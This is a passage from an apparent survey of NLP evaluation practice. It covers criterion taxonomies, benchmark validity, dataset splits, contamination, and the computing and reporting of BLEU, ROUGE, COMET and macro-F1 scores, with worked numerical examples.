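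Criterion and mode are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. In 2020, Belz and colleagues treated a gain in translators' working speed as a way of measuring translation quality. In QCET, the speed with which users complete a task is a separate criterion. Either choice is defensible, but annotators need to know which one QCET uses. This matters less to someone planning a new evaluation, who can choose a criterion first and write the question to fit it. QCET is therefore likely to be more dependable for designing evaluations than for interpreting old papers.

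Raters may conflate even well-separated criteria. Belz, Mille and Howcroft point to studies in which scores for apparently unrelated criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlate at 0.93 to 0.99, even when the researchers collected them separately to avoid this. Good systems may be good at both, or raters may be giving their overall impression twice. A researcher could find out which by including texts that are good on one criterion and bad on the other, like the two Mozart questions.

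A vocabulary taken from current usage may also preserve the mistakes in it. Belz and colleagues chose this approach on purpose, arguing that a list of what people *ought* to measure is hard to justify objectively and might rest on little more than opinion. They are right that a description of existing practice is enough to establish whether two evaluations measured the same thing. But it can't establish whether that thing was worth measuring, and it can leave ideas vague. QCET's definition of fluency, for example, is that a better system "produces outputs that are more fluent". The definition is circular because of a sensible rule against using the name of one criterion to define another, and an accompanying note is more helpful, describing text that flows and that readers take in without stumbling. Still, Howcroft and colleagues had said that their 71 criteria were not ready for use as a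 standard, and that a standard set should draw on research in other fields, such as the long-running study of readability.

Some studies also need criteria that no list contains. One definition of hallucination in the 2025 survey covers missing or wrong information that could lead to errors in treatment after a patient leaves hospital, and a hospital would be foolish to replace it with a more standard one. QCET lets users add such criteria to any branch, though the risk is a slow return to 204 names. Schmidtová and colleagues reasonably suggest reusing a published definition where possible, and otherwise explaining why the existing ones are unsuitable and testing the new one with annotators first. An author who also says where the new criterion belongs in QCET's tree shows readers which existing criteria are closest to it.

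The vocabulary helps only if people use it. Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that names and definitions still varied widely four years after the 2020 papers. They conceded that the original list was unwieldy and hard to learn, and built an interactive browser for the taxonomy. Authors can get most of the benefit just by printing the exact question that raters answered.

### Benchmarks and the abilities they claim to test

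Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "language understanding" directly in a text, as a rater can with grammaticality. A benchmark's creators therefore have to define the ability, choose tasks that require it, and argue that the score reflects it. Construct validity depends on all three steps.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. The reviewers found some argument or evidence of validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks. Whether a definition is contested is debatable, and when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, average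 agreement across all questions was moderate (kappa 0.524).

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these figures and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That conclusion is too strong, because a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The figures do show that users often have to trust that a benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show what a closer examination involves. Its creators describe it as a probe of "informal reasoning". To solve a problem, a model has to understand a short story, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these. The creators gave their own model a calculator to help with the arithmetic, but the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so one team may test with a calculator and another without. Bean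 and colleagues would have the model answer with a formula for the scoring program to evaluate. They would also label each problem by how much reading and reasoning it demands. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores. The same score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

Researchers sometimes disagree about the task itself. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners, most of them academics, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common tasks. Translation had the highest average rating, 5.26. Natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had the lowest, 3.93, with individual ratings from 2 to 6. The ratings are impressions of clarity, so two people could both give translation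 a 6 and have different tasks in mind.

Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how well a benchmark tests it. In translation, the problem is mainly with the benchmarks, since practitioners thought the task was well defined but its metrics were poor. In summarisation, people also disagree about the task itself. The creators of the XSum dataset say that it tests whether a model can produce new wording and handle varied subjects, while those of CNN/Daily Mail say that theirs tests knowledge from outside the text. A better metric can help with translation, but it won't make those two datasets test the same ability. Subramonian and colleagues therefore want benchmark creators to state which abilities they think the task involves, what counts as a correct output, and what anyone could conclude from a very high score.

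Researchers can also check whether benchmark results fit the labels that benchmarks are given. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept their creators claimed to measure, and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, with rankings about as similar between the two groups as within each.

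BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, but its accuracy score may also reflect reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both errors the same way. In the data from Desai and colleagues, model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. This is a practical problem because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

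The format of a test can matter more to how models rank than its subject does. Desai and colleagues found that, on a subset of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Benchmarks that used an LLM judge mostly formed their own cluster.

Weak agreement between two bias benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues also did not correct for general ability, which could make a strong model do well on almost everything. BBQ accuracy may therefore reflect general ability more than reasoning, though it would be a doubtful measure of bias either way. Agreement between benchmarks can also support a label. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much better with other tests of excessive refusal than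 with any of the tests of ability. Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores, so benchmark creators can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing ones it resembles before naming it.

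## Choosing datasets and splits

Two teams that agree on what to measure can still measure it on different data. Each team chooses its datasets, a version and split of each, and often a subset of the items, and any of these choices can change which system scores highest.

### Which datasets, and how to combine them

Suppose system A scores 90, 60 and 70 on three datasets and system B scores 80, 75 and 68. B has the higher average, but A leads if the evaluator leaves out the second dataset. The method of combining the scores matters too. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe several alternatives to the ordinary average, and two of them give different winners here:

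| Summary | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 73.3 | 74.3 | B |
| Average without the second dataset | 80 | 74 | A |
| Geometric mean of all three | 72.3 | 74.2 | B |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |

A does well on average rank because this method counts A's 2-point win on the third dataset as much as B's 15-point win on the second. No method of combining scores is right for every purpose. Someone whose texts resemble the second dataset should choose B, whichever system comes out ahead in the table, but can know this only if the paper reports all six scores.

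The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first on a real benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of over 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets, and the order of the top three was different in almost 60 of them. Many of the models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close and their ranks easy to change. About 50 of the models never came first, whichever four tasks were used.

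NLP researchers seem to spread their work over more datasets than researchers in neighbouring fields do. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the catalogue Papers With Code to study dataset use in machine learning from 2015 to 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, and concentration had risen over the period. It rose more slowly in NLP, if at all; the direction of the trend there depended on the statistical model. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all dataset use across machine learning.

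When researchers concentrate on the same few datasets, their scores are easier to compare, but they all miss whatever those datasets leave out. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight GLUE tasks they describe require a model to relate two pieces of text, which favours designs that process both together.

### Which version, and what counts as a match

Datasets with the same name can have different contents. In *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020) examined a task in which a system finds the entities in a sentence and the relations between them. Given "Marie Curie worked at the Sorbonne", it should find a person, an organisation and an employment relation.

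ACE05, one of the two main benchmarks, had 10,573 sentences according to a 2014 paper and 14,521 in the copy that Taillé and colleagues prepared. The two versions had almost the same number of entities and relations, so the difference may just come from how software divided the text into sentences. But a 2019 paper that used the same preparation steps reported 6,642 relations, compared with about 7,100 in the other two versions. The licence forbids researchers from sharing their prepared copies, so published counts are the main way for readers to check the data, but few papers gave detailed counts.

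The papers also disagreed about when an extracted relation is correct:

- *Strict*: the system must find the exact words of both entities and label their types correctly.
- *Boundaries*: the exact words are enough, so calling the Sorbonne a place instead of an organisation costs nothing.
- *Relaxed*: the system must get the types right, but for a name of several words it need only label one of them correctly.

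Taillé and colleagues scored their own models under the Strict and Boundaries rules. On ACE05, Boundaries added 2.5 to 3 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. It added almost nothing on the other benchmark, CoNLL04, where each type of relation always joins the same two types of entity, so a model that gets the relation right nearly always gets the entity types right too.

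Three papers compared their own Boundaries scores with earlier Strict scores. One of them reported 63.4 on ACE05, apparently ahead of the best Strict result, 62.8. Boundaries scores are typically 2.5 to 3 points higher than Strict scores, so the paper's Strict score would be about 60.5 to 61, below the earlier result. This estimate is rough because the gap varies by system, but the claimed lead of 0.6 points is smaller than the typical gap.

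### Standard splits and random splits

Many older datasets have a standard split, which later papers adopt so that their scores are comparable. But after years of work on one test set, researchers may favour methods that happen to suit it.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They selected nine taggers whose published results on a *Wall Street Journal* corpus were the best of their time, and got six to run. On the standard split they reproduced the published ranking, and the differences between all the taggers were statistically significant. They then retrained and retested the six on 20 random splits, and did the same with a subset of the corpus that a single expert had relabelled. The table gives the number of random splits on which the second tagger in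 each pair was significantly better than the first.

| Pair | Original labels | Relabelled subset |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the taggers' ranking held on the random splits, with the clear exception of Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which was only 0.13 percentage points on the standard split. Part of the reason is that Gorman and Bedrick applied a stricter significance threshold to the random splits because they ran so many tests. But the threshold doesn't explain why Stanford scored lower than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 random splits of the relabelled data. They recommend adding random splits to the usual evaluation, though they needed a computing grid to retrain the largest tagger so many times.

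Random splits also have a weakness, because they can test a system on sentences from articles that are partly in its training data. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. Shuffling sentences would spread that article across the training and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this overlap as the reason scores were slightly higher on random splits.

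In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued that this optimism is a general problem. For seven tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples, such as tweets from a later day or articles from another news source. They also tried two deliberately harder splits of the original data. One put the longest sentences in the test set, and the other, the "adversarial" split, made the test set as different from the training set as they could manage. The table shows five of the tasks, where a score of 1 means no errors and 0 means no better than random guessing.

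| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Spotting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits gave more accurate estimates on average, but they overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independent test sets, or biased splits if those are not feasible.

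Testing a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* on a Chinese news agency's English reports arguably changes the domain as well as the data, but Søgaard and colleagues say users would expect the tagger to work on such text. They also found that a simple classifier could tell the new sample from the original tuning data only slightly more often (69%) than it could tell the original tuning and test data apart (64%).

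The dispute arises partly because the researchers asked different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know which of two systems is better, while Søgaard and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a system will do on new text. If a random split inflates two systems' scores equally, their ranking is still correct. The evidence that it can inflate them unequally is one example from tagging, where removing a component of the tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. This example shows that the ranking can change, but one case can't establish that it often does.

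Later work has not produced a single rule. Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed repeated splits over several datasets, with an estimate of how likely one model is to beat another. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) attributes the lack of consensus to experiments with too few languages, datasets and models. Dhar and colleagues conclude from their review that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, which seems right. A team with a new tagger can report results on the standard split for comparison with earlier work and add random splits to check whether a small lead persists. A clinic that wants to sort next year's messages should train on older messages and test on recent ones, with each patient's messages all in either the training set or the test set.

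Teams that use the same test set can still treat the tuning data differently, and some add it to the training data for their final model. When Taillé and colleagues did this on ACE05, their main model's average Strict score rose from 59.6 to 61.2, enough to change which system has the best reported score.

### Which items are left out

Researchers sometimes drop items that seem irrelevant. Taillé and colleagues found that one relation extraction paper had used only the ACE05 sentences that contain a relation, for both training and testing. They could see this only in the paper's code. Sentences without relations matter because a system can wrongly report relations in them. Suppose a test set contains 100 relations, and a system finds 60 of them but also reports 40 that don't exist, half of them in sentences without relations. Its precision and recall are both 60%, so its F1 is 60. If those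 sentences are removed, precision rises to 75% and F1 to 66.7, though the system is no better.

Sampling is a more common reason for leaving items out. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed 212 papers that tested the models behind ChatGPT, from its release in November 2022 to October 2023. Of these, 88 (42%) compared systems on different amounts of data, typically ChatGPT on a random sample and its competitors on the full benchmark. Many samples had only 10 to 50 items. With ten items per system, even a difference of 7 correct answers to 3 is not statistically significant. Some papers stated the size of the full dataset prominently but gave the sample size only in a footnote or appendix.

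### Contamination

Everything so far assumes that the systems have not seen the test items. Evaluators could once ensure this themselves, because the training and test data came from the same dataset. Now the developer of a language model chooses the training data, usually without publishing it, and someone else writes the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early warning. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on programming problems from the site Codeforces, but outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

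Evaluators can cause contamination too. Balloccu and colleagues found that 90 of the 212 papers had used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. This exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, sometimes along with the correct answers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this material the company trained on. The total could be too high because the reviewers assumed that a paper used a whole dataset unless it mentioned a sample, or too low because they left out items sent through OpenAI's API before March 2023, when the policy still allowed training on those as well.

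A private test set prevents only some of these problems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types:

- *Direct*: the training data contains the test items, perhaps paraphrased or translated.
- *Derivative*: the items are secret, but the model has read the documents they came from, such as published medical case reports.
- *Temporal*: a question asks for a prediction, but the answer became known before the model's training ended.
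- *Distributional*: the items are new but follow a familiar pattern, so the model fails when someone changes the names or numbers.
- *Acquired*: the system finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the test items secret addresses only direct contamination. Whether other types of contamination invalidate a score depends on what the score is meant to show. If a model has read the case reports on which a medical test is based, a high score can still be fair evidence of medical knowledge, but it is poor evidence that the model can reason about an unfamiliar case.

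Disclosure about contamination is still rare. Zhang and colleagues checked the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data, four through open training data and five through published analyses. The standard was lenient, because a published analysis counted even if it was poor. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 documents, including developers' reports on new models, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 21% mentioned direct contamination at all, 5% fully reported how it had been dealt with, and none covered all five types of contamination. The two readers who coded the documents often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and half of the documents came from just seven organisations. Even on a much more generous reading, most documents would lack an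 adequate account of contamination.

Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has seen a test set by testing the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text perform near chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. It proposes that benchmark creators release a matched twin of the test set as a control for later checks. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, four of the most popular benchmarks, have no such twin.

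Disclosing a problem with a test set helps only if later researchers act on it. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from systems that answer questions about pathology images. One team acknowledged that a test set overlapped with training data and reported its score on a filtered version. Several later teams used the unfiltered set and presented it as an independent test, although all of its cases appeared in their training data.

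### What to fix and report

An evaluator can settle most of these matters before running any system, when the scores can't yet influence the choice:

- **Datasets.** Choose them for their relevance to the claim, and say why. Report the score on each one beside any average, including those that turned out badly.
- **Version.** Give the release and the preparation steps, with counts of sentences and labels in each part of the split. For relation extraction, Taillé and colleagues also want every paper to report a Strict score.
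- **Split.** Publish the list of items in each part, and state whether the final system trained on the tuning data. If the claim is about new text, include a test set from a later date or another source.
- **Items.** State the rule for dropping or sampling items and how many remain. Score every system on the same ones, which often means rerunning an older system instead of copying its published score.
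- **Contamination.** For each benchmark, report what anyone checked and how. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an answer, with a note on whether nobody could check, nobody did, or the developer is keeping the result confidential.

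## Computing automatic scores

Once the data is fixed, an evaluator has to turn a system's outputs into a number. BLEU, ROUGE, COMET and macro-F1 are common metrics, but each name covers several calculations, and researchers often don't report which one they used.

### BLEU

BLEU begins with four precisions. The first, p₁, is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. A match counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

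BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the output has c words and the reference has r, both counted over the whole test set, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The penalty stops a system from raising its score by translating only the easy words. An output of 90 words against a reference of 100 loses about a tenth of its score. In an example from the SacreBLEU documentation, the precisions are 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7% and there is no penalty, which gives a score of 20.8.

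Besides the treatment of capitals, several settings change the result:

- Tokenisation affects how many words match. If the reference is "a rich-text editor" and the output is "a rich-text viewer", two of the output's three words match. If the program splits "rich-text" in two, three of four match.
- Smoothing replaces zero counts with small values. Without it, an output that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero, however good its other precisions are. This rarely matters for a whole test set but often does for a single sentence.
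- With several references, a sequence counts if any of them contains it, so scores rise. The program also needs a rule for choosing which reference's length to use in the penalty.

Post scored one system in 12 translation directions with three common ways of tokenising the text. The choice of tokeniser changed BLEU by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by about 1 on average. No fixed correction would work, because the same tokeniser can raise one score and lower another. WMT's own tokeniser raised the German–English score by 1.8 points but lowered the English–Russian score by 1.3. Mistakes can distort scores even more. Some older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and accidentally doing the same to the reference would have raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post admits that an early version of his own workflow altered the references and shifted scores by half a point.

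These figures apply to comparisons between papers that use different settings. Post did not test whether the choice of settings changes which system wins when one team scores both systems with the same settings.

SacreBLEU avoids the problem by fixing the references and the tokenisation. It records its settings in a signature such as this one, from the documentation of version 2:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

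In order, this means one reference, capitals left as they are, no adjustment for very short texts, WMT's standard tokenisation, exponential smoothing, and the software version. If two papers print the same signature, their settings match. However, the signature can't show whether the user supplied untokenised text, as the program expects. The 2018 version also recorded the test set and the languages, which are missing from the newer example, so authors should state those separately. Naming the metric doesn't replace giving the signature, even when the software is well known. TorchMetrics' *sacre bleu score*, a documentation page for another scoring library, notes that SacreBLEU and the NLTK toolkit tokenise text differently.

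### ROUGE

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, is the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each variant has a recall (the share of the reference that the output matches), a precision (the share of the output that matches the reference) and an F1:

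F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "The museum closed on Monday" and the output is "The museum was shut on Monday". Four words match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 4/5, precision is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. Two pairs of adjacent words match, so ROUGE-2 recall is 2/4, precision is 2/5 and F1 is 0.44. A paper could report 80, 67, 73, 50, 40 or 44 as the "ROUGE" score for this sentence.

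In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how much the less visible settings affect ROUGE scores. He took a simple baseline that summarises a news article by copying its first three sentences, and scored it on the CNN/Daily Mail dataset under different configurations. The table gives the change from the original ROUGE program's F1 scores.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
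| Reduce words to their stems ("closed" to "close") | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Don't split the summary into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Split it at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the five leading models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Every change in the table is larger than the typical gap between leading models. The exact sizes come from one dataset and one baseline, and would differ with others.

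Papers rarely give enough detail to check for such differences. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE scores and found that 5% listed the settings and 35% cited a software package. Only 20% met his basic test of reproducibility, which a paper could pass by citing a package and its settings, citing a package that has no settings, or releasing complete evaluation code. He compares this with the 39% of psychology studies that one project reproduced, but that project repeated experiments, while Grusky checked whether papers contained the information needed to repeat a calculation.

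Grusky also tested 17 packages against the original program on about 13,000 summaries, and only one matched it throughout. Of the papers that cited a package, 76% cited one with errors. If papers that cite no package use faulty ones at the same rate, more than 2,000 papers have used one. Their scores may not all be badly wrong, because a package fails the test if any of its common variants differs from the original, and the test measures how many scores differ, not by how much. Google's package, for example, computed ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correctly without stemming, but its default version of ROUGE-L gave a different score for 97% of summaries.

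Some errors are widespread. The package that most researchers use to evaluate image captions computes F1.2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Its version history suggests that a developer took the 1.2 from an option for a different variant of ROUGE. On the news summaries, using F1.2 would add 1.21 points to ROUGE-L. A paper that cites this package passes Grusky's reproducibility test, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a score is correct.

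Between 2019 and 2020, another package added stemming as an option and later turned it on by default. The paper that introduced the language model BART seems to have used the package with stemming off, so anyone who installs the current version and keeps the defaults will get different scores.

As a demonstration, Grusky chose a faulty package and a convenient configuration that raised his three-sentence baseline's ROUGE-1 score from 40.34 to 73.89, far above the best model's published 47.78. Nobody would believe a score that high, but a gain of one or two points from the same cause would look like ordinary progress.

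### COMET

Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, which count matching words, COMET is a language model trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Such learned metrics agree with human judges much better than BLEU does, but they also introduce new ways for scores to differ.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored the same translations with the same COMET model in two versions of its software. The newer version raised the English–German score from 0.796 to 0.837 but lowered the English–Chinese score from 0.911 to 0.862. A researcher with an outdated copy of Python gets the older version automatically. Numerical precision can matter too. Cutting it from 32 to 16 bits made no meaningful difference, but an 8-bit setting raised the English–German score from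 0.822 to 0.852. The metric agreed with human judges about which of two systems was better in 88.5% of cases at 32 bits, but in only 38.5% at 8 bits.

COMET can also give surprisingly high scores to useless outputs. Zouhar and colleagues replaced one system's translations with text in the wrong language, unrelated sentences or nothing at all:

| Text scored | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested |
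|---|---|---|
| The system's translation | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Its translation into the other of these two languages | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| Its translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Unrelated sentences in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.329 |

A Russian reader is unlikely to consider Ukrainian text nearly as good as a Russian translation. BLEU has many faults, but it would catch most empty and wrong-language outputs, since an empty output or one in another script shares almost nothing with the reference. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving empty and wrong-language outputs a score of zero, and using BLEU or chrF alongside COMET as a check.

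A subtler problem is that COMET's scores depend on the human ratings it was trained on. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained the model without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples, its average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. In another experiment, they trained a model on translations labelled with the year of the WMT data they came from. Changing the label on the test translations from 2019 to 2021 raised their average from 0.737 to 0.749, because the 2021 training examples had better ratings. The year labels are artificial, but the metric could learn to give higher scores to a subject or style in the same way. A COMET score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean the same quality in every language pair, yet many papers average COMET over languages. Zouhar and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of languages in which each system wins.

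"COMET" refers to many models, so a score means little without the model's name. Of 417 papers with COMET scores in their tables, 50 (12%) did not name the model. Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a tool that prints a signature with the model, the numerical precision, and the versions of Python and the COMET software. The signature does not include how empty and wrong-language outputs were handled, so authors need to describe that separately.

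### Two formulas called macro-F1

Even in classification, where each predicted label is either right or wrong, there are different ways to combine the results for several classes into one score. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the individual classes. The other averages precision and recall across classes, then computes F1 from those two averages.

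Consider a classifier that has to label 900 items of class A and 100 of class B:

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| A (900 items) | 90 | 810 |
| B (100 items) | 10 | 90 |

It labels 100 items A, and 90 of those labels are right, so its precision for A is 0.90. But it finds only 90 of the 900 items in A, so its recall is 0.10. For class B, the two values are the other way round:

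| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/900 = 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | 90/900 = 0.10 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.18** |

The average of the two F1 scores is 0.18. With the other formula, the averaged precision and recall are both 0.50, so F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. Averaging first lets the high precision for A offset the low precision for B, and the high recall for B offset the low recall for A.

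Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower score and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is small when precision and recall are similar within each class. In simulations with mildly uneven classes, it was no more than about 2 percentage points, still enough to change a close ranking. They recommend averaging the F1 scores because the second formula scores classifiers that strongly favour one class too highly.

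Neither formula is a pure measure of skill, however. The classifier above labels a tenth of the items in each class A, so its answers carry no information about the true class. It can be compared with two other classifiers that ignore their input, one that flips a coin and one that always answers A:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average of F1 scores | F1 of averages | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
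| Labels a tenth of each class A | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always answers A | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

(For the last row, the precision for B counts as zero, since the classifier never predicts it.) The coin beats the constant answer under one definition of macro-F1 and loses to it under the other. Only average recall (macro recall) gives all three the same score. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that this holds for any classifier that guesses, and that macro recall doesn't depend on the proportions of the classes in the test set. The average of F1 scores partly rewards a classifier for predicting each class about as often as it occurs. That can be useful if the test set has the same proportions as the application, but many authors say they use this average because it treats all classes equally,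 which it doesn't.

Both versions of macro-F1 are in use. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines it as F1 of the averages, while a 2015 competition in SemEval, an annual series of NLP contests, used the average of F1 scores. In 2023, a SemEval team reported that it hadn't known during training that the organisers were using F1 of the averages. A single score can also have several names. When every item has exactly one label, micro-F1, micro-precision and micro-recall all equal accuracy.

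Opitz read 42 overview papers, spanning five years, in which the organisers of SemEval classification tasks explain how they ranked the entrants. Only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. Most (73.8%) either gave no reason for choosing it or used only a phrase such as "as is standard", and 14.3% gave a weak reason, typically that the classes were unbalanced. Opitz reports that 10.9% gave a sensible argument, though the other percentages leave five papers, or 11.9%.

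The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked systems by macro recall, and two tied for first with 68.1. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9 but the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall also varied less between classes, from 64.0 to 69.8, while that of one of the winners ranged from 51.4 to 87.8. Macro recall was a reasonable choice, but it would also have been reasonable to choose a metric that placed the fifth system higher.

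### How authors choose and describe metrics

The same gaps appear across text generation. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, 102 of which evaluated a system. It found 283 metric names in 634 uses. Many names were variants of the same metric, and the survey grouped them into 38 families. Another 76 metrics were new, but their creators named and proposed only eight for others to use.

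About 63% of the papers that used BLEU or ROUGE gave no details of the implementation. This fits with Grusky's finding that 35% of papers cite a ROUGE package, although his review covered two decades. The exact 63% figure is uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately about implementation details in a test on four papers, and they changed the question afterwards without reporting a new test.

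For 76.9% of metric uses, the paper gave no reason for the choice. In another 10.3%, the reason was that earlier work had used the same metric, and in only five cases the reason was that the metric agrees with human judgement. Following earlier work is a fair reason to include a metric if the aim is to compare scores with that work, but it doesn't show that the metric suits the task. Without the implementation details, it doesn't ensure that the scores are comparable either.

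In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) used the catalogue Papers With Code to study a wider range of tasks. They analysed more than 3,500 NLP results (4,812 according to the main text) from 2000 to 2020. BLEU appeared for 61.1% of the 491 datasets and ROUGE for 23.2%. BERTScore, a 2019 metric that compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, didn't appear at all, though it had had little time to spread. Many entries listed only "ROUGE" or "BLEU" without the variant. Volunteers and software had filled in the catalogue, so the original papers may specify some of the variants, but anyone comparing systems through the catalogue wouldn't see them.

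The naming problem extends across machine learning. The catalogue contained 812 different metric names. Blagec and colleagues set aside 271 they couldn't identify and reduced the rest to 187 distinct metrics. They want authors to state the exact variant, such as "ROUGE-1 F1", give the formula, and cite a reference implementation or release their own code.

### When overlap with a reference is good evidence

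Even a correctly computed score can be the wrong one to use. Overlap with a reference is a weaker indicator of quality when many different outputs would be acceptable.

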